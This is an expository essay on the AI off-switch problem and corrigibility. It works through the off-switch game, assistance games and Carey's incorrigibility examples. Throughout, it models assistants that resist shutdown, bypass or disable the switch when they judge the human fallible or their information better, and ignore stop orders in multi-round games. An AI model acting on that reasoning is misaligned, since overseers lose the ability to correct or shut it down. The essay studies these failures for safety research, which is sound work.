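# Does maximising expected benefit make an AI assistant accept shutdown?

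## The off switch, the assistant's objective and what counts as corrigible

An off switch gives people a last resort against a machine that goes wrong. Simple software has no means of interfering with its off switch, but an AI agent that plans ahead and acts on its own might. It could disable the shutdown code, block access to the button, talk its operators out of pressing it, or build a second agent that has no button. An AI system is *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists human attempts to correct it or shut it down, and does not manipulate the people making those attempts. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion in *Corrigibility* (2015) and tried to write down a goal that would guarantee it, but none of their candidates met every condition they had set.

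In the mathematical models that researchers have built of the off switch, an AI assistant whose only aim is to do people good is sure to accept shutdown only under narrow conditions, even though shutting down when they want it off would seem to be part of that aim. Much depends on what "doing people good" means, and the phrase has at least three different readings.

### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

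Decision theorists describe a goal with a *utility function*, which assigns a higher number to an outcome the more the agent prefers it. An agent seldom knows what outcome an action will have, so it calculates the *expected value* of the action's utility by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest total.

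Suppose a robot gets a utility of 1 for delivering a cup of coffee and 0 otherwise. If there is a one in ten chance that somebody switches it off on the way, its expected utility is 0.9. Disabling the switch first raises that to 1, even though survival is not part of the goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares and colleagues hold that the same reasoning applies to almost any utility function, and to changes of goal as well as shutdown. An agent that maximises one function will give a low score to a future in which its programmers have made it maximise another.

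Whether "almost any" is justified is disputed. The best-known formal support is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains the theorem and then criticises it. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. Shutdown is a state with no exit, while the other moves lead to states where the agent still has choices. When the rewards are reshuffled among the states, at least as many of the reshuffled versions favour staying on as favour shutting down, because staying on leaves the agent more states that might have a high reward.

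Thorstad objects that this result counts possible agents and gives little information about any actual one. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with the value of a state in one of the rooms would produce an agent that goes to that room instead, but the first agent still acts on its own values. He also considers a designer who replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The same theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering the network. The count therefore depends on how the modeller represents shutdown.

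In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent may have many goals at once. Survival can serve one of them yet conflict with the whole set if the set includes respect for what people want. His example is a dog with something in its mouth. The dog wants to eat it but, once told to drop it, would rather drop it. A preference for staying on may likewise give way once somebody asks the agent to stop. A designer can also deliberately choose a goal that survival does not serve. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the primary goal of getting itself turned off.

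These objections seem right as far as they go, but they leave standing a more modest claim, that staying on is useful for most goals when each is taken singly and treated as settled. Whether a particular agent resists shutdown depends on what else it values and on what it infers from the request. Those two factors could lead an assistant that exists to benefit people to accept shutdown.

### What Soares and colleagues require

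The conditions that most later work starts from concern an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates them compactly, and in plain words they come to this:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
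4. Any further agents that it builds, including its own successors, obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues include the third condition because an agent with a strong enough incentive towards shutdown, and no access to its own button, might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it. Thorstad leaves this condition out of his own formulation because he thinks an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe does nothing wrong by encouraging people to stop it. Both points are fair, but the first concerns an agent that provokes people into pressing the button by doing damage, while the second concerns one that warns them truthfully.

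The fifth condition rules out a machine that never does anything, which would meet the first four. It can also conflict with the fourth. An agent working on a construction project may have to write control software for heavy machinery, and making that software respond to a shutdown command takes time away from building, the agent's normal goal. Soares and colleagues leave open how much of that time the agent should give up.

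Corrigibility in their informal sense covers more than the shutdown button. It also rules out attempts to manipulate or deceive the programmers, and it includes a tendency to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly defines a corrigible system broadly, as one that cooperates with corrective interventions or, more generally, helps to keep its developers or users informed and in control. The wider sense matters for an assistant that leaves the button alone but keeps its user from learning of a reason to press it.

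### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues gave their agent a utility function that its programmers had written, but did not model what the programmers wanted. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the human's interests too. It describes an *assistance game*, in which the human and the AI share the human's payoff, but the AI does not fully know what that payoff is.

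The assistant is considering one action, such as sending a payment, and it moves first. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, tell the human what it proposes and wait, or switch itself off. The human gets a move only if the assistant waits, and she then either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action is worth *U* to the human, where *U* is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. Shutdown is worth zero.

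| Assistant's move | Payoff if the human would switch it off | Payoff if the human would let it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | *U* | *U* |
| Wait for the human | 0 | *U* |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human knows *U*, but the assistant has only a *belief* about it, meaning a probability for each value *U* might take. A *policy* specifies what a player does in response to everything they might observe. For example, an assistant's policy might be to wait whenever a payment exceeds a hundred pounds and otherwise act at once. *Deference* means choosing to wait.

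Waiting and acting differ in only one cell of the table, where the human would press the switch, so whether waiting is better depends on when she would press it. If she presses it exactly when *U* is negative, waiting replaces losses with zeros and gives up no gains. This is the core of the proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an uncertain assistant has a reason to defer to a rational human.

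The table depends on several assumptions, which Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. The human and the assistant have exactly the same payoff. Asking for approval doesn't lower that payoff, since an approved action is worth as much as an unapproved one. There is only one round. Most importantly, the human in the original game knows everything the assistant knows, but the assistants people worry about most are the ones likely to have information their users lack. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that the model also covers any situation in which an agent can hand a decision to a human, with or without a literal switch.

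### Three readings of a benefit-based objective

The requirement that the assistant benefit people can set a threshold. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call a policy *beneficial* if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral level. Using zero is not restrictive, because one can shift any utility scale so that zero marks the required level. A beneficial policy has to avoid doing harm on average, but it need not be the best available.

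The phrase can also ask for a maximum: a *benefit-maximising* policy is one that no available policy beats. Suppose that a proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which and would stop only the harmful version. Then the two policies compare as follows:

Acting at once gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4; waiting gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

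Acting at once yields 4, which is above the threshold of zero but below the available maximum of 6. A designer who asks only for a beneficial policy has no grounds to reject it, even though it bypasses the off switch.

A corrigible assistant can also fail to meet the threshold. Nayebi describes an assistant that always waits and always tells the truth, paired with an overseer who approves everything. The action is worth −2 and shutdown −1, so the human ends up with −2 even though the assistant violated none of Soares and colleagues' standards. No policy could have reached zero in this example, because shutdown is also worth less than zero. But even if shutdown were worth 0, the overseer would still have approved a loss of 2.

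Requiring the assistant to maximise expected benefit is stricter and looks more promising, since waiting is the best policy in the payment example. But which policy is best depends on the alternatives and on what the human does. Garber and colleagues therefore search for the best pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant. Whether the assistant waits under the best pair depends on what each player knows.

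The remaining reading is closest to engineering practice. Nobody can give a machine the human's true utility function, so a real system would pursue a learned proxy for benefit, and the proxy may be wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent whose task is to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans. Its programmers expect to be able to voice their dissatisfaction if it misbehaves. The agent works out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists anyone who tries to stop it from drugging them, because by its own measure the drugs benefit people and shutdown would be a loss.

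Errors of this sort can also be hard to correct, because many partly learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid the updates that would correct them (Hudson, 2025, *Corrigibility Transformation*). *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which the human's goal is for the agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful for that goal, so the agent comes to count them as rewarding in themselves, and it may then stay on to keep collecting the reward.

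Whether a system accepts shutdown depends largely on whether it treats its proxy objective as final or as an estimate. Suppose the proxy scores an action at +3 when the true value is −5. A system that treats the score as final counts being switched off only as a loss of 3, but one that treats it as an estimate can take the human pressing the switch as evidence that the estimate was too high. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents tend to resist human override, but concedes that its argument assumes a settled goal and that the conclusion can reverse without that assumption.

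Whether maximising expected benefit makes an assistant accept shutdown depends on how the objective is defined. On the threshold reading it does not, as the payment example shows. Under a true maximum it does only in some games. With a proxy, even the favourable results hold only to the extent that the proxy is accurate or the system allows for the proxy being wrong.

### Behaviour and motive

An assistant can accept shutdown or avoid damage for more than one reason. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) gives the example of an agent crossing a street as a car speeds towards it. The agent hurries to the pavement because damage would make it harder for its principal (the person it answers to) to correct it. An agent whose goal was to stay intact would also hurry to the pavement.

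Soares and colleagues care about the system's motive. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", and compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. Their formal conditions therefore concern incentives. In this literature, a utility function incentivises an action when that action has higher expected utility than the alternatives. The term does not imply that the system has feelings or conscious wishes.

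Carey and Everitt test behaviour instead. Their conditions, obedience, vigilance and caution, concern what the assistant does, how the human responds and the consequences for her. They acknowledge that corrigibility is partly about intention, since Soares and colleagues say that the agent must not *attempt* to manipulate anyone. Capturing this, they say, would probably take a formal theory of intent. Behaviour is easier to check because it requires neither access to the system's internals nor the assumption that it maximises a utility function. This is useful when the system is a trained network whose goals, if it has any, nobody specified.

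Most of the formal work on the off switch judges an assistant by which move its policy selects. Within a model, this misses less about motive than one might expect, because a policy covers every situation in the model. An assistant that would resist only when it could get away with it therefore has a different policy from one that never would. A laboratory testing a trained system sees only the situations it stages, which leaves a wide gap between observed behaviour and motive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* expresses the hope that a crisp distinction exists between an agent that is truly corrigible and one that only appears so while deceiving its developers. If it does, training might instil true corrigibility, which might then carry over to situations that no test had covered.

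## Why uncertainty about what people want gives a reason to wait

If an assistant aims to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what would benefit her, it can learn something from whether she presses the off switch. The best argument that maximising expected benefit is enough to make an assistant accept shutdown rests on this observation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in the off-switch game, the expected benefit of waiting for the human's decision is at least as high as that of any other move, provided she knows what the proposed action is worth to her and decides accordingly.

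### The incentive to wait

As before, *U* is the action's value to the human, and shutdown is worth zero. Let *p* be the probability that she allows the action once the assistant has asked, which can differ from one value of *U* to another. Write E[…] for an average over the assistant's belief about *U*. The incentive to wait is then

E[*pU*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The first term is the expected benefit of waiting, since an action she allows yields *U* and one she stops yields zero. The second is the most benefit the assistant can expect without her, which it gets by acting if the action looks good on average and switching itself off if it doesn't.

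We can prove that the incentive is never negative by comparing waiting with each alternative. The advantage of waiting over acting at once is E[*pU*] − E[*U*] = E[(1 − *p*)(−*U*)]. A rational human who knows *U* allows every action worth zero or more (*p* = 1) and stops every harmful one (*p* = 0). The factor 1 − *p* is therefore zero unless the action is harmful, in which case −*U* is positive. So the advantage equals the probability of harm multiplied by the average size of the harm when it occurs, which cannot be less than zero.

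Self-shutdown yields zero, so the advantage of waiting over it is E[*pU*]. With the same human, E[*pU*] is the probability that the action helps multiplied by the average gain when it does help, so this advantage cannot be negative either.

The formula subtracts the value of the better alternative, so the incentive to wait is the smaller of these two amounts. If the assistant assigns some probability to the action helping and some to it doing harm, both amounts are above zero, and waiting is better than either alternative.

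Whatever *U* turns out to be, waiting yields the larger of *U* and zero, and no move in the game can yield more. Waiting is therefore best even if the assistant's probabilities are badly wrong, which is a large part of the theorem's appeal. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) criticises the hope behind the theorem, which is that if the assistant always defers, designers need not worry that it is very hard to write down a reward function that captures what people want.

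### An example with numbers

Suppose that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. The three moves compare as follows:

- Acting at once gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.
- Waiting gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.
- Self-shutdown gives 0.

The incentive to wait is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. This is the expected harm the human would prevent, because acting at once causes a loss of 1 in 30% of cases. As in the payment example, acting at once is beneficial but does not maximise expected benefit.

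Wängberg and colleagues show that the expected payoffs depend only on how likely the action is to help, the average gain if it helps, the average loss if it harms, and how likely the human is to judge correctly in each case. The two-valued belief therefore gives the same answer as a belief spread over a thousand possible values of *U* if these quantities match.

### How much confidence matters

The proof applies however confident the assistant is. Neth illustrates this with an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible*, in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6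 × 30 = 18.

Neth then makes Rob more confident by moving the range to between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40, while asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob should still ask, but the incentive has dropped from 8 to 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly find that, for a bell-shaped belief, the incentive approaches zero as the belief narrows and shrinks as the action's expected value moves away from zero in either direction.

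An assistant that is certain of *U* gains nothing by asking, but it also has no reason to avoid the switch if the human is sure to decide correctly. The theorem establishes the sign of the incentive but not its size. The size matters because even a small chance of human error, or a small drawback to asking, can outweigh a very small incentive.

In much of AI research, uncertainty about the reward doesn't affect what an agent does, because the agent works with averages. If it can never learn more about its reward, its designers can replace the uncertain reward with the average and get exactly the same behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, an essay by Russell, explains why this replacement fails when further evidence about the objective may arrive. In the example above, replacing the gamble between +1 and −1 with a flat 0.4 makes no difference to an assistant that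 has to decide alone. If a human can intervene, however, the flat figure leaves out the three cases in ten in which she would have stopped the action, and those cases are the whole reason for waiting.

### The switch as a source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older result about the value of information. In a version that I. J. Good published in 1967, somebody who maximises expected utility can either choose now or learn something first without giving anything up. Learning first is never worse in expectation, because the new information either leaves the choice unchanged or leads to one with higher expected utility given that information.

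In the off-switch game, the assistant learns from the human's decision only whether *U* is positive or negative, not how large it is. That is enough here, because the assistant needs to know only whether the action is better than shutdown, which is worth zero.

Neth points out that the comparison is imperfect. Good's decision-maker learns something and then remains free to choose, whereas an assistant that waits has handed the choice to the human. This makes no difference if the human is always right. If she says no, the action must be harmful, and an assistant that was free to ignore her would stop anyway. But if she might be mistaken, an assistant that was free to ignore her might act differently from one that had to obey.

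An off switch that is triggered at random tells the assistant nothing about whether its action is good, so it gives the assistant no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of lightning. Suppose a storm cuts the power in 30% of cases, whatever the action is worth. Waiting through the storm then has an expected benefit of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which is worse than the 0.4 from acting at once. The human in the earlier example also stops the action in 30% of cases, but waiting for her gives 0.7 because she stops it in the cases where it would do harm.

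A standard identity in probability theory separates the two effects:

E[*pU*] = E[*p*] × E[*U*] + Cov(*p*, *U*)

The first part, 0.28 here, is what waiting would be worth if the interruptions came at random. The second, 0.42, is the covariance, which measures how closely the human's permission follows the action's value. The two add up to 0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the same split for a bell-shaped belief. When the covariance is zero, waiting is worth some fraction of E[*U*], so it is never worth more than the better of acting and self-shutdown.

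"The Off-Switch Game" attributes the difference between its result and that of Soares and colleagues to whether the button press depends on what the agent's action is worth. On this account, the earlier work in effect treats the press as unrelated to that value, like a lightning strike, so the best one can achieve is an agent that is indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. This explanation is persuasive, but it also shows that the theorem depends on the human deciding whether to press the button based on the action's worth. If an operator shuts a system down on a fixed timetable, or because of an unrelated budget cut, the press carries no information about the action, and the theorem gives the assistant no reason to leave the switch alone.

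### Why the assistant does not switch itself off

An agent that welcomes shutdown too eagerly would be useless. Wängberg and colleagues list four proposed remedies for resistance to shutdown, and one of them is to build an agent that prefers to be off. It would do little damage, since it would shut itself down as soon as it was able to do any. (The others are uncertainty, indifference to the outcome, and keeping the agent unable to learn that shutdown is possible.)

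The uncertain assistant has no such preference, because switching itself off would give up every case in which the human would have let it proceed. This holds even when the action looks bad. If the probabilities in the example are reversed, so that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.7, acting at once gives −0.4, self-shutdown gives 0 and waiting gives 0.3. The assistant should still put the proposal to the human, since she may know that this is one of the good cases. Self-shutdown does as well as waiting only when the assistant is certain that the action can't help.

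### What extra uncertainty costs

A real assistant has to choose which action to propose, so it needs some idea of what the human wants. This limits how uncertain a designer should make it, even if uncertainty makes it defer. In the basic game, making the assistant as uncertain as possible would do no harm, because asking takes no time or effort and the human never errs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine the drawback of making an assistant more uncertain by imagining a designer who programs one for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary across the customer base, and the assistant will receive a noisy observation of what this customer wants. The designer can make the assistant more uncertain, and so strengthen its incentive to wait, by having it treat the observation as less reliable than it is. But the assistant delivers the most benefit when its uncertainty matches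 what the evidence warrants, so adding more reduces the benefit. For a given gain in deference, the reduction is larger when the assistant has more actions to choose among.

In the hotel example, suppose Alice asks for somewhere quiet near the station in a town with fifty hotels. If Rob treats her request as mostly noise, he proposes a hotel more or less at random. She turns it down and has nowhere to sleep, even though Rob has deferred to her perfectly.

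Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that, in general, building systems that people can turn off is likely to reduce the value those systems can generate. In their summary, an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. Their theorem does not require designers to add artificial doubt. A designer who adds it anyway gives up some benefit to make the agent more deferential, and an objective made up of benefit alone gives no reason to do so.

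### Russell's case for assistance games

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, argues more broadly in *If We Succeed* (2022) that AI research has been built on the mistake of giving machines a fixed objective to pursue, even though people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he proposes three principles instead. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour, which includes commands, requests, choices and even inaction.

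Russell thinks AI systems must have this uncertainty to be "provably beneficial to humans" however intelligent they become. The proof gives this claim some support because it assumes no limit on how well the assistant plans. A better planner would also find that waiting is best, as long as the human still knows what each proposal is worth to her. That condition becomes harder to meet as the assistant's knowledge outgrows hers.

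He also cites a result that, under certain assumptions about its initial beliefs, an assistant that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people, which is the threshold sense of benefit. Another result he cites is that such an assistant tends to leave alone features of the world whose value to people it doesn't know. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds support from a different model, in which the human signals her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from the signals. The paper proves that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational.

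Russell's claim that such a machine will in general defer to human control is broader than the theorem, which supports it only for a human who decides correctly. He lists human irrationality among the open problems. A machine that assumed perfect rationality might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that she wanted to lose. Russell also worries that a machine could gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The off-switch game cannot represent this because it fixes *U* before anyone moves.

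The theorem therefore supports his programme without establishing it. Its guarantee uses all of these assumptions:

- The assistant maximises the human's expected utility and has no other goal. Neth adds that the link to Good's theorem also requires it to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.
- The human knows what the action is worth to her, allows it if that value is at least zero, and stops it otherwise.
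- The assistant knows that she decides in this way, and it doesn't misread her answer.
- Asking costs nothing and leaves her preferences as they were.
- There is one proposed action and one decision.
- Her decision is the only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

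The incentive is strictly positive only if the assistant also believes that the action might help and might harm. The result depends most on the assumption about the human's knowledge and judgement, which justifies setting *p* to 1 for every helpful action and to 0 for every harmful one. Without that step, waiting can lose benefits or allow harm.

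## How human error, confidence and the cost of asking remove that reason

People misjudge proposals, answer in a hurry and press the wrong button. The theorem assumes that none of this happens. If the human sometimes errs, or if asking takes up some of her time, an assistant that maximises expected benefit may do better by bypassing the switch. How much error or lost time would make bypassing better depends mostly on how confident the assistant already is.

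### Human error

Return to the action worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and suppose that the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting now gains 1 when she rightly allows a good action and loses 1 when she wrongly allows a bad one:

0.7 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × *e* = 0.7 − *e*

Acting at once still gives 0.4. The assistant therefore waits while *e* is below 0.3 and bypasses the switch once *e* exceeds 0.3.

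Waiting and acting have different results only when she refuses, so the choice depends on how likely her refusals are to be right. At an error rate of 0.35, she wrongly stops a good action in 24.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.35) and rightly stops a bad one in 19.5% (0.3 × 0.65). More than half of her refusals are mistakes, so the assistant expects to do her more good by not giving her the chance to refuse.

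The stakes and the error rates need not be equal. With the quantities that Wängberg and colleagues identify, acting at once beats waiting when

P(helps) × P(she stops it, if it helps) × average gain > P(harms) × P(she stops it, if it harms) × average loss

The left side is the good she would wrongly prevent, and the right side is the harm she would rightly prevent. (The version printed in their paper can never hold, because of a slip in its first term. This one comes from subtracting the value of waiting from the value of acting.)

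The assistant has a reason to bypass her only if she is too cautious. Suppose she allows every good action but misses half of the bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, still more than the 0.4 from acting without her. If she instead stops every bad action and half of the good ones, waiting is worth only 0.35, and the assistant bypasses her. This counts against telling a reviewer to refuse when in doubt. Careless approval still lets harm through, and when an action looks bad on average, it can make self-shutdown better than asking.

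Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Few people would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is nearly certain of what it should do and the toddler could not tell whether something was wrong with the driving. If the toddler presses the switch at random half of the time, waiting for the toddler's decision is worth half as much as driving on.

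An adult can be in the toddler's position too. *The Veto Variable* summarises work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that when a human is not perfectly rational, an agent that infers her preferences and acts on them can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. In the running example with *e* at 0.35, obedience leaves her 0.05 worse off on average. Judged by expected benefit alone, the disobedient assistant is better, as long as its probabilities are right.

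### The cost of asking

Let *c* be the cost to the human of dealing with a question, in the same units as the action's value. Waiting is now worth 0.7 − *e* − *c*, so the assistant waits only if *e* + *c* is below 0.3. If the human errs 10% of the time, the assistant stops asking once *c* reaches 0.2. In the second hotel example, Rob's incentive to ask Alice was only 0.5, and the disruption of phoning her during a meeting might outweigh that.

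*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* adds a cost of asking to its model. The robot then asks only when the expected improvement exceeds that cost, so a robot that is certain of the human's utility function never asks, even if she would always answer correctly. The paper advises a human who values the off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages. But if questions really do take up her time, a robot that ignores this cost is no longer maximising her benefit.

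Cost and error also trade off against each other. An assistant can submit a 200-step plan to the human as a whole, but a long plan is hard to judge, so *e* rises. It can instead ask her about one step at a time, which makes each judgement easier but incurs *c* 200 times. An assistant that sorts her email and asks about every message makes few mistakes but is of little use. One that maximises expected benefit will ask about the doubtful messages and file the rest.

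Filing an email without asking is different from disabling an off switch, but the off-switch game treats both as acting immediately. An assistant could file the email without asking and still stop if its user told it to. The cost of asking is therefore a reason to ask less often, but a weaker reason to disable the switch. Human error is a reason to do both, because a mistaken shutdown loses just as much whether or not the assistant asked first.

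### How confidence lowers the threshold

A more confident assistant stops asking at an error rate far below 30%. Neth works this out for the second hotel example, where Rob is already 90% sure that Alice wants the booking. If her answer is misleading with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, against 40 for booking at once, so Rob stops asking when *e* passes about 1.2%.

Her answer could mislead Rob because the line might garble it, or because she might be lying, deceiving herself or holding out for something better. Neth adds that anyone who thinks a 1.2% error rate is too pessimistic can construct a similar example with any rate above zero by making Rob more confident.

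In these examples the human is equally likely to err about trivial and momentous matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which she allows an action worth *U* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

The number β measures how erratic she is. At zero she is always right, and as β grows her answers approach coin tosses. At β = 1 she allows an action worth +1 about 73% of the time and one worth +3 about 95% of the time, so she mostly makes mistakes about actions that matter little.

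For this human, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact limit. If the assistant's belief about *U* is a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

The proof is short. Take a positive μ, so that acting beats self-shutdown. The advantage of acting over waiting is then the average of *U*(1 − *p*), the value of whatever she would stop. This can be rewritten as

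*U*(1 − *p*) = exp(−*U*/2β) × *U* / [exp(*U*/2β) + exp(−*U*/2β)]

Multiplying a bell curve by the first factor rescales it and moves its centre down by σ²/(2β). The remaining fraction takes opposite values at *U* and −*U*, so its average is zero when the shifted curve is centred on zero, that is, when μ equals σ²/(2β). For any larger μ the average is positive and acting is the better choice. When μ is negative, the same argument applies in reverse, with the AI shutting itself down instead of acting, so the danger comes from positive μ.

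Suppose σ and β are both 1, and the assistant then learns enough about the human to halve σ. The table shows the effect for an action whose expected value stays at 0.3.

| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest μ at which the assistant waits | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Value of waiting | about 0.37 | about 0.23 |
| Value of acting at once | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability that the action does harm | 38% | 27% |

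The human is as reliable as before, and the assistant still estimates a more than one in four chance that the action will harm her, but it now bypasses the switch. The limit depends on the square of σ, so halving σ cuts the limit to a quarter. β would also have to fall to a quarter of its value to keep the limit where it was.

If the assistant is certain of *U*, its incentive to wait is −(1 − *p*)*U* when *U* is positive and *pU* when *U* is negative. Neither can be above zero, and each equals zero only if the human is sure to decide correctly. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues swap these two cases, but their conclusion is right.) At the opposite extreme, the assistant has no opinion and μ is zero. It then waits however erratic the human is, because even a slight tendency to stop bad actions is better than a guess.

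### Fully updated deference

An assistant defers because it has something to learn from the human. If it learns well, it will have less left to learn, and its reason to defer will fade as it becomes more capable. That reason is gone once a refusal from the human would no longer change the assistant's mind, which can happen before the assistant is certain. Critics of the uncertainty approach, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, call this the problem of *fully updated deference*.

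Within the model, defenders can correctly answer that an assistant no longer needs an off switch once it has learned what people want. If its beliefs match the evidence, it bypasses the human only when doing so is better for her on average. But people want an off switch mainly for when the assistant's beliefs are wrong, and an assistant can become confident without becoming right. Neth makes this point about the prior, the probabilities the assistant starts with. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to specify a correct one, which is presumably as hard as specifying human preferences correctly.

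A more promising reply is that an assistant's uncertainty varies from one action to another. After years of booking hotels for Alice, it may be sure of her taste in rooms but unsure whether she wants it to sell her house. A new kind of decision has a large σ, which gives the assistant a reason to ask. This helps to the extent that the assistant recognises the decision as new. If it treats selling the house like booking a hotel, it will carry its confidence over to the sale.

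Some overconfidence comes from how an assistant makes its estimates and has little to do with how much it has learned. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot estimated a human's utility function from 30 noisy comparisons. A version that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the human. Three versions that kept a spread of possibilities sometimes did, and they made similar decisions even though some approximated the spread more crudely. The paper likens the first version to a neural network that gives no measure of its own uncertainty. Designers can avoid that fault by building systems that track their uncertainty, but even well-founded uncertainty would still fade as the assistant learns.

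### Staying on to learn more

An assistant with another source of information about *U* may disable the switch in order to use it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned. Suppose that the human errs 10% of the time, while a record of her past choices gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. For the action worth +1 or −1, the options compare as follows:

- Acting at once gives 0.4.
- Waiting for her gives 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6.
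- Disabling the switch, consulting the record and following it gives 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65.

The assistant disables the switch because, if she pressed it in the meantime, her judgement would decide the matter, and her judgement is less reliable than the record. If the assistant could consult both the record and her, and were free to ignore her opinion, the value would rise only to 0.653. Her opinion therefore adds almost nothing, even though she is right nine times out of ten. If the human never erred, waiting would give 0.7, and no other source could improve on that.

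Further rounds also give an assistant a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose it has a hundred rounds in which to act and two possible actions, one worth +1 per round and the other −1. It proposes one, and the human presses the off switch. The assistant infers that the other action is the good one, so staying on would be worth up to 99 over the remaining rounds. In the one-round game, a press meant both "not this action" and "stop", and the assistant had no reason to follow one without the other. Here, a benefit-maximising assistant has a reason to abandon the action it proposed but ignore the instruction to stop.

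The problem in this example goes away if the human has a third answer, which rejects the proposal but leaves the assistant running. She would then press the switch only if nothing else the assistant might do was worth having, so the press would again be evidence that it should stop. But she would have to judge everything the assistant could go on to do, and she is likely to be wrong about that more often than about a single proposal.

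### Wrong priors and wrong models

The calculations so far assume that the assistant's beliefs are reasonable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when they contain a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games. In the paper's first game, a machine chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows which value is correct. A programming error has a 10% chance of having flipped a sign in the machine's reward function, so that it scores the risky path at 2 or 54. The machine's beliefs don't include the possibility of such an error.

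The faulty machine always takes the risky path, whatever the human tells it. In 5% of games this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected benefit is negative whatever she does.

Carey then adds an off switch on the risky path, but it doesn't help. By the faulty score, continuing is worth 2 or 54 and shutting down is worth 0, so shutting down is wrong under both possibilities the machine considers. The machine assumes that the human errs less than 1% of the time, yet it can explain an order to shut down only as one of those errors. Its uncertainty about what she wants doesn't lead it to accept shutdown, because neither of the possibilities it considers is true.

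If the programmers instead hard-code shutdown, so that the order takes effect whatever the machine calculates, the human can direct the machine to the safe path and switch it off if it disobeys. Her expected benefit is then 0.9. But this too fails if the machine can reach its goal by a route on which the switch does not work. The faulty machine takes that route because its calculations include the chance that the human will order a shutdown.

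The earlier theorems don't cover these games because, as Carey explains, they show that an assistant's departures from its orders do no harm on average if its beliefs are correct given the evidence, and the faulty machine's beliefs are not. The 10% error rate is invented, so the games show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be. Carey's example is a flipped sign, but a wrong prior or a badly chosen discount rate (the weight a system gives to later rewards) can have similar effects.

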